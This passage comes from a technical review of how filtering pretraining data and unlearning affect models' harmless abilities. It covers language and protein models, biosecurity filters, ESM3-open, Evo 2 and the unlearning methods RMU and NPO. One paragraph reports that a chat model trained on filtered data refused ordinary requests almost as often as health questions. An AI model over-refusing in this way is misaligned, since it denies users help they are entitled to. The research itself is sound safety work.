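All these tests measure success by agreement with a retrained model or with text chosen beforehand. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about training data. A ranking of documents is useful mainly for the training run it describes. But if researchers can work out what the high-ranking documents have in common, they can use that property to select text from other corpora without computing influence again.

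Matlin and colleagues propose comparing rules derived from attribution with simpler ones, such as rules based on perplexity or a classifier, on a corpus that was not used to find the rules. Every method would get the same total compute, including the compute spent on discovering the rule. They say their position fails if the rules derived from attribution do not perform better.

Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to make a small language model less toxic. Deleting the top-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent, but worsened perplexity by 21 percent and lowered performance by 13 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Penalising the model for learning from a small share of tokens was far more effective, cutting toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original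 level while leaving the model about as fluent. The size of the side effects therefore depended heavily on whether the researchers acted on documents or tokens.

By Matlin and colleagues' standard, the results so far are mixed. Influence scores beat BM25 in the grammar experiments, where computing them took about 190 GPU hours. But BM25 was better at finding sentences with "himself" and "herself", and image similarity nearly matched unlearning in a fraction of the time. Quirke and colleagues did not test a simpler method of choosing tokens. None of these studies derived a rule from one corpus and tested it on another.

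A forecast can support one decision and mislead on another, so usefulness for decisions is also a less demanding standard than it appears. Suppose a developer is considering two virology filters and will accept a rise of up to 0.05 in the loss on immunology.

| Filter | Forecast rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Broad | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The forecasts correctly rank the narrow filter higher, but they wrongly suggest that both filters are acceptable. Matlin and colleagues require researchers to set limits in advance on losses in adjacent abilities, and to check whether losses exceed those limits after every change to the data. This would catch the mistake, but only after the developer had paid for a training run.

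### Damage to abilities nobody targeted

Most of these tests measure whether attribution can find the data behind an ability that the researchers chose in advance. A developer who plans to filter out virology text has the opposite problem, because they already know which text to remove but need to predict which other abilities will suffer.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the researchers tested each retrained model on all 15 rules. Removing the influential sentences for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, and on any other rule by a median of 0.3. On average, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on other rules in the same grammatical category and by 0.4 points on rules in different categories. These figures compare the retrained models with models trained on the full corpus, so part of the loss may come from training on less text.

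Related rules also had more influential sentences in common. Two rules from the same category shared an average of 11.7 percent of their 60,000 sentences, compared with 5.8 percent for rules from different categories. A forecaster might use this overlap to predict collateral loss, by counting how many of the sentences that support immunology would be removed with the virology texts. The averages fit this idea, but they do not test forecasts for individual pairs. The two rules about quantifiers, for example, shared only 5.0 percent even though they are in the same category. The researchers also used influence to choose which sentences to remove, whereas a filter selects documents by subject.

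A direct test would start with a subject filter and a list of harmless subjects. Before retraining, the forecaster would add up the influence of the filtered documents on each harmless subject. The developer would then train several models with the filter and several with a random removal of the same size. Comparing the measured losses with the forecasts would show whether the forecasts ranked the subjects correctly and predicted how large each loss would be. Forecasts from word counts and text similarity, which take far less compute, could be scored on the same results.

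Retraining takes most of the compute in such a test, and researchers have already done a good deal of it. If they kept the retrained models, they can test them on more abilities without retraining again. For instance, researchers could test Quirke and colleagues' two retrained models to see whether the tokens that support the biosecurity benchmark also support general biology.

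## What language models lost when their training data was filtered

Several teams have trained language models with and without a subject filter and compared them on harmless subjects. None of the four main studies tested a forecast made before training. But the researchers reported facts about the text they removed, such as its share of the corpus and how much of it was not about the filtered subject, so we can ask whether a forecaster with only those facts would have predicted the losses.

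In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table compares this study with the three others.

| Study | Removed | Share removed | Harmless abilities tested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, keyword filter | Biology related to threats | 8 to 9% of documents | General knowledge, common sense, reading, school and college biology | MMLU down 1.7 points, common sense and reading within a point |
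| Chen and colleagues | Weapons-related science | Depends on the filter's threshold | Chemistry and biology, general knowledge, maths, code, prose | No significant drop at the chosen threshold |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 3 to 50% of tokens | Biology, other science, other subjects | Slight loss in biology, more with aggressive filters |
| Roland and colleagues, main experiment | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp code (all, or all but one) | 1% or less | Web text, code and papers combined | Compute ratio of 0.99 |

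These losses are small, but most of the tests cover broad subjects. A forecaster would expect the largest losses in subjects close to the removed text, and the studies tested few of those.

### What a keyword filter takes with it

*Deep Ignorance* filtered training data with a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on threat-related biology. A term was kept only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences across these and papers on general biology were in the threat-related papers. The filter removed any document that contained two or more of the terms. This took out 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in the final stage, which was shorter and used more scientific text.

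The 40 percent rule is itself a data statistic, and it can help predict side effects because it allows up to 60 percent of a term's occurrences to be in general biology. A random sample of the blocklist includes "memory B cells", "complement activation", "neutrophil degranulation" and "inactivated vaccine", all ordinary immunology terms. An article about how vaccines work could easily contain two of them. A forecaster with the list would therefore expect the filter to remove many technical articles on immunology, including much of the text that supports the field's rarer facts.

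The team's tests were unlikely to detect such a loss. MMLU has no immunology category. The team tested high-school and college biology separately, but left virology and medical genetics out of that test because they overlap with the target. It counted medical subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge among 53 subjects largely unrelated to the filtered text. A drop in two or three of those subjects would barely change the average.

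The reported scores are also hard to interpret. The team trained some models on data filtered by the blocklist alone and others on data filtered in two stages, where a classifier reviews the documents the blocklist flags and restores some of them. The table shows accuracy in percent. The harmful knowledge test has 868 multiple-choice questions, and guessing would score 25 percent.

| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Harmful knowledge | MMLU | LAMBADA |
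|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 34.0 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3 | 43.9 | 51.8 |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8 | 43.2 | 48.9 |

When the blocklist was used in both stages, MMLU fell by 1.7 points. The four biology subjects are unlikely to account for the whole drop, because if all 57 subjects counted equally, those four would have to lose an average of 24 points each. Either the filtering also hurt other subjects or some of the drop was chance. Heineman and colleagues saw scores on a different benchmark vary by 1.7 points within a single training run.

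Other results in the table also suggest a lot of random variation. The two-stage filter removes less text than the blocklist, so using it in the main stage should have done less damage, but it did not raise MMLU in either comparison. LAMBADA, the last-word test, rose by seven points in one filtered model, which no statistic about the missing biology would have predicted. The team also reports two LAMBADA scores, 47.1 and 51.9 percent, for what appears to be the same unfiltered model.

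Filters also remove text unrelated to the target subject. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist flagged 98 percent of those on the target subject, but only 44 percent of all the documents it flagged were on that subject. The classifier did not correct all of these mistakes. For example, the two-stage filter removed a news article about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

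If such mistakes are common, the model may be less accurate about the economy and sport in 2020 and 2021. A forecaster who listed the sciences closest to virology would miss this side effect. Counting the words in the removed documents would reveal it, because "Covid" would appear in many articles on unrelated subjects.

### Narrow and broad filters

A developer can make a filter broader or narrower by changing how suspicious a document must look before the filter removes it. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to score documents for harmfulness and tried several score thresholds for removing them. For each threshold, they trained a model from scratch on the filtered text and compared it with a model trained on unfiltered text.

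At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on questions about weapons-related science from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. None of the harmless abilities dropped significantly. Broader filters mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology, as expected given their similarity to weapons-related science.

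The lack of a significant drop is limited evidence that filtering left harmless knowledge intact. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance on the harmful questions. If it was about as weak on harmless chemistry and biology, it had little knowledge to lose. The two scores on the harmful questions each have a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the difference between them is uncertain by about 0.6. If the harmless tests have similar margins, they could not distinguish a half-point loss from no loss.

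One objection to subject filtering is that a narrow filter achieves little, while a broad one removes much of biology and chemistry. At the chosen threshold, the model kept two thirds of its advantage on the harmful questions, which partly supports the claim about narrow filters. *Deep Ignorance* provides evidence against the objection as a whole. Its blocklist reduced accuracy from 36.3 to 24.4 percent, about the level of guessing, on a version of its harmful knowledge test that did not show the model the answer options together, while MMLU fell by less than two points. But the blocklist may have removed much of the technical immunology in the corpus, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, would hardly register that. The objection is therefore hard to assess without tests of specialised biology.

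The filtered models still did well on questions about threat-related biology when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Kandpal and colleagues' results for rare facts suggest that counts of supporting documents do not predict this ability.

### Why removing tokens costs less than removing documents

In the corpus of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford filtered for medicine, the document filter flagged 18 percent of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing whole documents instead of individual tokens would therefore delete about as much non-medical text as medical text. Much of that non-medical text may be biology, since it appears in documents about medicine.

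The document filter also misses a lot of medical text. Only 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens, so roughly three in five contained some medical text but passed the filter. One page in Rathi and Radford's data describes a hydroponic farm and briefly mentions the risk of E. coli and salmonella. A document filter has to delete the whole page or keep the medical sentence, whereas a token filter can remove only that sentence. They cite earlier work on cleaning web text that also found unwanted passages in otherwise harmless pages.

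To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When both methods made the models equally worse at medicine, token filtering harmed their performance in biology less. The filters that removed the most tokens made the models worse at everything.

They then trained models of 1.8 billion parameters, with each filter at the threshold that best balanced missed medical text against wrongly removed text.

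| Measure | Document filter | Token filter |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown on medical text | About 30-fold | More than 7,000-fold |
| Biology questions | About the same as with token filtering | Slightly worse than with no filter |
| Other science and non-science questions | No noticeable loss | No noticeable loss |

Rathi and Radford present the biology results as charts and do not state a slowdown for biology to compare with the 7,000-fold figure. The pattern is clear, but their description is not precise enough to check a forecast of the size of the loss.

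The large difference between the two slowdowns fits the earlier calculations from document counts, in which most of the damage came from losing the last few supporting documents. A document filter leaves many scattered medical sentences, and the model learns from them. Rathi and Radford also tested this by randomly changing some token labels. When most labels were correct, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. The same reasoning suggests that a neighbouring subject can lose a lot of its text without much harm if enough remains.

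The slight loss in biology may understate the damage to subjects close to medicine. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, so their filter was meant to remove these subjects. A developer who wanted to keep immunology would need to test it separately. Rathi and Radford also removed medical documents and tokens from the biology texts they used to measure loss, which makes the measurement cleaner but leaves out passages where the two subjects mix.

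Filtering can have side effects other than lost knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Another model was trained with a form of token filtering that replaces medical tokens with a placeholder. It refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that this model had learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A forecast that covers only knowledge of harmless subjects would not predict the unwanted refusals.

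They also cite earlier work in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity. That loss is easier to anticipate from the data, because filtering out toxic text also removes the examples a model could use to learn to recognise it.

### What replaces the removed text

When a filter removes a tenth of the corpus, the developer can train on less text, repeat some of what remains, or add new text. The *Deep Ignorance* team repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of documents so that the filtered and unfiltered training sets had the same number of examples. A forecast based only on the removed documents would be the same in all three cases.

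One can extend the earlier formula to cover replacement. If a fact had n supporting documents, the filter removes r of them, and the replacement text adds a new ones, then:

predicted change in accuracy = b × log₁₀((n − r + a)/n)

In the earlier example, a virology filter removed 1,400 of the 2,000 documents about a fact in immunology, and the forecast drop was 4.2 points. If the filter removes 9 percent of the corpus and the developer fills the gap by repeating the remaining text, the 600 surviving documents count as about 660, and the forecast drop is 3.9 points. If the developer instead adds general biology that includes 900 new documents about the fact, the forecast drop is 1 point. With more than 1,400 new documents, the formula predicts an improvement.

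A comparison in *Deep Ignorance* seems to support this. In the final stage of training, the two-stage filter removed 5 percent of the documents. The team replaced them with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the proportion of scientific text about the same. The resulting models scored higher on MMLU than models that used the blocklist in the final stage, by 1.6 points in one pair and 0.7 in the other. But the two-stage filter removed about half as many documents as the blocklist, so the improvement could come from removing less, from the replacement text, or from chance. To isolate the effect of replacement, the team could have trained two models with the same documents removed and filled the gap with biology for one and random web pages for the other.

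The value of the lost text also depends on how much compute the developer has. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested filters designed to improve the quality of a corpus instead of removing a subject. They applied five standard filters to 670 million tokens of raw web text, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, passing over the text many times, and measured loss on three other collections of text.

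Models trained with little compute did better on the filtered versions, but models of 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text when trained for long enough. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions. The text these filters discarded therefore hurt small or briefly trained models but helped large models trained for longer.

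Most developers train with far too little compute to need every available web page. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole of a 240-trillion-token web crawl would beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. If a filter removes a tenth of the corpus, a developer with plenty of spare web text can replace it with little loss of general ability. Specialised text is scarcer, so if the filter removes most of the technical articles on immunology, there may not be enough others to replace them.

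### Whether the damage grows with model size

Filtering removes a subject more thoroughly from large models than from small ones. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more training data for larger models. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, while the gap on the retained text stayed small. Rathi and Radford found that the gap for medicine also widened as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, so small differences at those sizes may be due to random variation.

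Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, so removing one subject makes little difference. Larger models gain more from the specific content of each subject. If this is right, the side effects should also grow with model size wherever a harmless subject depends on the removed text. For example, a large model may have learned many of its immunology facts from virology papers and could lose them if those papers were removed, while a small model may know almost no immunology even with the papers included.

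Rathi and Radford found that, given enough compute, broad filters came closer than narrower ones to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss on other subjects. The broad filters removed nearly all the medical text, but also some of everything else. Rathi and Radford reason that large models need fewer examples, so they can still learn the other subjects from the text that remains.

As models grow, they may recover the biology that the remaining text covers well but fall further behind on facts that appeared mainly in the removed papers. A calibration run on a small model could then overestimate the first kind of damage in larger models and underestimate the second. Measuring the two kinds separately at several model sizes would be more informative, with harmless facts sorted by how much of their supporting text the filter removes.

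### How simple forecasts would have done

The simplest forecast is that a model gets worse at every retained subject in proportion to the total amount of text removed. This forecast would have worked well for two experiments by Roland and colleagues. In one, they trained models on short children's stories in 48 topics and left out three or four topics at a time. If the topics were equal in size, about 93 percent of the stories remained on average, and the compute ratio on the topics never removed was 0.96. In the main experiment, more than 99 percent of the text remained, and the compute ratio for the core was 0.99.

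This forecast gives the same number for every retained subject, so it cannot identify which are most at risk. It also fails for the removed topics. Models trained without the stories about a deadline or time limit still reached a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, presumably because children's stories on different topics share so much language. A forecast based only on the number of stories on that topic would have predicted a much larger loss.

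A neighbouring subject usually loses only part of its text. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, so the filter missed about half of the text on the subjects it was meant to remove. The models ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects. A virology filter that took half of the text about immunology might do similar damage there. That estimate agrees with the count-based forecasts, in which losing half the supporting documents has only a modest effect. But the filter in the experiment removed a random half, whereas a virology filter would not select immunology texts at random.

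The count-based rule would have predicted too small a drop for *Deep Ignorance*. If every fact lost 9 percent of its documents and accuracy rose by 8 points with each tenfold increase in documents, MMLU would fall by about 0.3 points, compared with the measured 1.7. The filter removed far more than 9 percent of the text on some subjects, and the 8-point slope comes from a different kind of test. Both could contribute to the difference, and part of the measured drop may be chance. The average share of documents removed is therefore not enough to forecast even the average score well.

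Counts of matching documents may overstate support for the correct answer even more for exam questions than for trivia. Mohri and colleagues searched web text for keywords from MMLU questions and had a language model judge the matches. In both college biology and medical genetics, about one in ten matching documents supported the correct answer, compared with one in three in Kandpal and colleagues' trivia sample.

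However, documents that do not state a fact can still be useful. Mohri and colleagues added web pages whose words had been shuffled to the training text. Small models did worse, but with enough training, a model of 330 million parameters did better with most of these mixtures than without them. Shuffling a page destroys its statements but keeps its words together, so the result suggests that models can learn something from co-occurrence alone. The experiment measured average loss on ordinary text, so it does not show how much co-occurrence helps with any particular fact.

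Developers can also measure the filter's accuracy before training. Rathi and Radford compared classifiers of different accuracy, each removing exactly 20 percent of tokens. The more accurate ones generally reduced the models' medical knowledge more for a given loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had a less encouraging result. Their most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

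The teams probably disagree because they measured accuracy on different kinds of text. Chen and colleagues used documents written by a language model, and they suggest that these differed too much from real training data. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on web pages from the corpus they planned to filter. A forecaster should therefore trust an accuracy figure only if it was measured on text like the training corpus.

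The most useful missing statistic is the share of each harmless subject that the filter removes. A developer could estimate it for immunology by running the filter on a labelled sample of immunology articles from the corpus and counting how many it flags, both overall and for individual facts. This would take little extra compute, since building the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* and running it on the entire corpus took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

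## Filtering experiments in protein and genome models

Proteins are easier to compare than articles. There is no exact measure of how closely an article about vaccines is related to one about virology, so forecasters have to rely on shared words or embeddings. A protein, however, is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and a search program can line up two chains and count the positions where they match. Proteins with a common ancestor often match at many positions. A developer who filters protein data can therefore measure how similar the removed sequences are to the ones that remain. Databases also record which organism each protein comes from, so developers can filter out viral proteins without relying on keywords.

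A protein language model learns from chains of amino acids much as a text model learns from sentences. *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (2024) explains that the model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Sequences to which the model assigns high probability tend to work better in nature, so biologists use these models to predict which mutations will damage a protein.

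### Nested virus filters

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reported the most detailed filtering experiment of this kind in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and about 49.5 million sequences from a public database. They used four filters, and each broader filter also removed everything the narrower ones did.

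| Filter | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The relatives of a viral protein are proteins from other organisms that match it at 30 percent or more of the aligned positions. Every model trained for the same number of steps, however much data the filter removed. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried only the two broadest filters.

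They tested each model in three ways:

1. They hid one amino acid at a time in proteins kept out of training and measured the model's loss. The unit is the nat, which is what the loss comes out in when the logarithm is the natural one.
2. They compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory data. If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.4 and the mutant 0.02, the mutation scores ln(0.02/0.4), or about −3. The result is the rank correlation between these scores and the measured effects.
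3. They used the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids touch when the chain folds, although they are far apart along it. For a protein with 200 amino acids, they took the 200 pairs rated most likely and counted how many really do touch.

### The cost to non-viral proteins

The table shows how removing all viruses changed the results of the largest model.

| Test | Viral proteins | Non-viral proteins |
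|---|---|---|
| Loss | Up 0.173 nats | Changed by at most 0.008 nats |
| Rank correlation with mutation data | Down 0.124 | Changed by less than 0.009 |
| Correct contacts | Down 2.80 points | Up 0.60 points |

A rise of 0.173 nats in loss increases perplexity by about 19 percent, while a rise of 0.008 nats increases it by less than 1 percent. As with language models, filtering hurt performance on the removed subject more in larger models, but it changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats at all five sizes.

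The improvement in non-viral contacts is probably not a real benefit of filtering. It is statistically significant across the proteins tested, but Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the significance test does not account for random variation between training runs. In their 650-million-parameter models, the change in non-viral contacts ranged from a loss of 0.57 points to a gain of 0.73, depending on the filter.

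The average over non-viral proteins could also hide damage to those most at risk. The broadest filter removed about 1.9 million non-viral sequences, about 4 percent of all non-viral sequences, because they resembled viral ones. The researchers did not test such proteins separately. On a larger sample of about 246,000 non-viral proteins, this filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by 0.002 nats. If the whole rise came from the 4 percent that resemble viral proteins, the loss on those proteins rose by about 0.05 nats, a third of the rise on viral proteins in the same sample. It could have risen more if the model got slightly better at the other non-viral proteins.

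The two narrower filters test the effect on adjacent knowledge more directly because they left many viral families in the training data. At 650 million parameters, performance fell mostly on the removed families. It also fell on some of the remaining families, but mainly those with few test proteins, for which the estimates are unreliable. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their models became good at a viral family by training on that family and gained little from training on others.

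### Which families lost most

The rise in loss was very uneven across viral families. Among families with at least 20 test proteins, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the rise in the largest model's loss. It made up only 18 percent of the viral test proteins and 3 percent of the viral sequences removed. This works out to an average rise of roughly 0.7 nats per retrovirus protein and 0.05 nats per protein from other viruses.

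The mutation test shows a similar pattern. The average drop across 31 laboratory datasets was 0.124, and the six datasets on retroviruses, with an average drop of 0.342, account for just over half of the total drop. The drop for Flaviviridae, the family that includes dengue, was 0.294, but this comes from only three datasets, so the true change could be zero. The drop for the influenza family was only 0.018 over nine datasets.

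Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best, with a loss of 1.05 nats compared with 1.64 for the next best family. Across 30 viral groups, the rank correlation between the unfiltered model's loss and the damage from the broadest filter was −0.52, so the groups the model predicted best tended to suffer the most damage.

A correlation like this can arise by chance. If the unfiltered model happens to do unusually well on a few test proteins, their family will seem both well known to the model and badly damaged by filtering. To avoid this, the researchers measured the unfiltered model's loss on one half of each family's test proteins and the damage on the other half.

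*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* found the opposite relationship in its grammar experiments, perhaps because a model could still learn a well-supported rule from the rest of the corpus. The virus filters removed whole families, and a model that had learned little about a family could not lose much. If this explanation is right, good performance before filtering is a warning sign for a subject that will be removed completely, but may be reassuring for a neighbouring subject that keeps most of its text.

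### What sequence counts would have predicted

The simplest forecast is that a model gets worse in proportion to the amount of data removed. This would have been right for non-viral proteins, since removing less than 1 percent of the sequences hardly affected average performance on them.

A prediction based on the number of sequences removed would have been badly wrong about viral proteins. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but at 650 million parameters it raised loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much (0.161 nats instead of 0.102). The narrowest filter already removed the retroviruses.

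Counting the sequences removed from each group would not have helped predict where the model's loss would rise most. Viruses that infect bacteria (phages) and unclassified viruses together made up about 70 percent of the viral sequences removed. Removing all viruses raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by 0.029 nats on this combined group and by 0.361 nats on human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, although the latter made up at most 13 percent of the removed sequences.

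Counting the relatives that remain for each protein after filtering might give a better forecast. Removing the non-viral relatives as well as the viruses raised the largest model's loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086 nats, so the model had been using proteins from other organisms to predict viral ones. The researchers did not remove an equal number of random sequences as a control, but the loss on non-viral proteins barely changed, which suggests that the smaller dataset was not the main cause.

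Non-viral relatives seem to have been especially important for performance on phages. The 650-million-parameter model's loss on phages and unclassified viruses was 0.068 nats higher with the broadest filter than with the narrowest, which left phages in the data. If the narrowest filter hardly affected phages, as the comparison of families suggests, then removing their non-viral relatives did more damage than removing the phage proteins. A forecaster who counted the remaining relatives could have expected a small increase in loss from removing the phage proteins alone.

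In *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025) used influence functions to find the training sequences that led ESM-2 to assign high probability to four well-known proteins. A standard search for similar sequences found some of the most influential ones, and influence declined as the number of differing amino acids increased. Such a search takes far less compute than calculating influence scores. However, they did not retrain the model without these sequences, so the result supports using similarity to rank sequences but not to predict how much performance the model would lose if they were removed.

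*Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* reports that models assign higher probabilities to proteins from some species than to those from others, whatever the protein, largely because databases contain different numbers of sequences from each species. A forecaster could use these counts to guess which groups of species a model performs well on, but would still have to check whether the guess holds for viral families.

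The best predictor that Maiwald and colleagues report is the unfiltered model's loss on each family. Measuring this loss requires a trained model, so it is not a data statistic. A developer might measure it with a public model trained on similar data. A very small model could not safely replace a calibration run, though, because removing all viruses raised the 8-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by only 0.006 nats and did not measurably affect its mutation predictions.

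A correct forecast of a model's loss might still not show how accurately the model predicts the effects of mutations. Across 217 laboratory datasets, Gordon and colleagues found that models did badly on proteins to which they assigned either low or extremely high probability. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, likewise report that larger models do worse at this task beyond a certain size. A filter that slightly raised the loss on a harmless protein might therefore improve the model's mutation predictions for it.

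### Models released with filtered data

The developers of ESM3-open, a public protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, used sequence similarity to decide what to filter from its training data. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes and Rives, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a protein model's performance depends closely on how many similar sequences are in its training data. The developers therefore removed viral proteins, proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and any sequence sufficiently similar to one of these. The filter removed 10.6 million sequences, or about 0.4 percent of the data, leaving 2.78 billion natural proteins according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

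They also trained a counterpart on unfiltered data with the same amount of compute. The table compares the two models. The structure score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately a model predicts a protein's shape.

| Test | Unfiltered twin | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, non-viral proteins (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Mutation effects, viral proteins (rank correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
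| Structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

ESM3-open did very slightly worse than its unfiltered counterpart on standard structure tests. These results agree with those of Maiwald and colleagues. A forecast based on the share of data removed would again have been about right for average non-viral performance.

A forecaster would also have reason to check whether the filter made the model worse at one group of harmless proteins. Hayes and Rives included all the known proteins of each organism on the list of dangerous organisms, and 147,000 of these proteins are non-viral. Many of the non-viral ones must be ordinary proteins that keep a cell alive and have close relatives in harmless species, so the filter would have removed close matches from those species too. The published averages do not show whether the model got worse at such proteins, but researchers could find out by grouping the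 non-viral test proteins by how many of their relatives the filter removed.

Evo 2 is trained on DNA instead of proteins. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that its training data contained more than 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code and excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, says that this exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses.

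Models can perform poorly on viral proteins even without filtering, so poor results alone don't measure a filter's effect. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* reports that ESM-2 predicted mutation effects less accurately for viral proteins than for cellular proteins. The unfiltered counterpart of ESM3-open had the same weakness.

Without an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, it is even harder to tell whether filtering hurt the model's performance on harmless tasks. Evo 2 was more than 90 percent accurate at telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, but a version also trained on the excluded genomes might have scored higher, lower or the same. The earlier Evo 1 can't serve as the comparison, because its developers trained it on about a thirtieth as much data, all of it from single-celled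 organisms and the viruses that infect them.

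## Damage measured after unlearning

Filtering affects a model only through the data it trains on, while unlearning algorithms add their own effects. Researchers have measured the damage by testing harmless abilities after unlearning. Most studies compare the unlearned model with the original instead of one retrained on filtered data, so their figures include any loss that retraining would also have caused.

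### What the algorithms optimise

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, write this as minimising the average of log π, where π is the probability the model assigns to a forget-set answer. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the updates continue long after the model has lost the answer. These updates change parameters the model also uses for harmless text, and with enough steps the whole model breaks down.

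Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. With π₀ for the answer's probability under the original model, β for a setting chosen by the developer, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), it minimises:

NPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(π/π₀))

Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (π/π₀)^β. At the start, π equals π₀, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. If β is 1 and the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the updates have almost stopped. NPO therefore tends to do less damage overall, but its first steps disturb the same neighbouring knowledge as gradient ascent.

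In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the original model acts as a teacher. The algorithm takes the teacher's next-token probabilities, lowers the one for the unwanted token, and trains the model to match the result. This fixed target gives training a natural end point. Side effects can still occur because the model may learn to avoid the token in harmless contexts that resemble the forget set. For example, a model trained not to name a viral protein in one kind of article may also fail to name it when explaining a vaccine.

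Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. On forget-set text, it pushes the activations at one layer towards a random direction, so the later layers receive little meaningful input. On retain-set text, it keeps activations close to their original values. A passage about vaccines may produce activations similar to those from a virology passage, and RMU may then disrupt both.

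Developers often add a similar safeguard to the other methods by continuing ordinary training on a sample of the retain set or by penalising changes to the model's predictions on that sample. The safeguard best preserves performance on text that resembles the sample. A sample of general web text may therefore preserve grammar and common knowledge but little knowledge of immunology.

### Knowledge holes

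In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless questions that unlearned models could no longer answer. They call such a question a knowledge hole if it is valid, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

They tested four methods, RMU, GAKL, LLMU and NPOGD, on models with 7 billion parameters. The forget set for RMU came from biology papers related to biological threats, and the forget set for the other three was 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. GAKL and LLMU both use gradient ascent. GAKL adds a penalty for changed predictions on retained text, while LLMU adds training on retained text and trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. NPOGD combines NPO with training on retained text.

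For the first search, a language model extracted keywords from the harmful examples in the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. For instance, instructions for mixing dangerous chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. After removing invalid questions and those answerable from the forget set, Ko and colleagues had 105 questions for RMU and 161 for the other methods.

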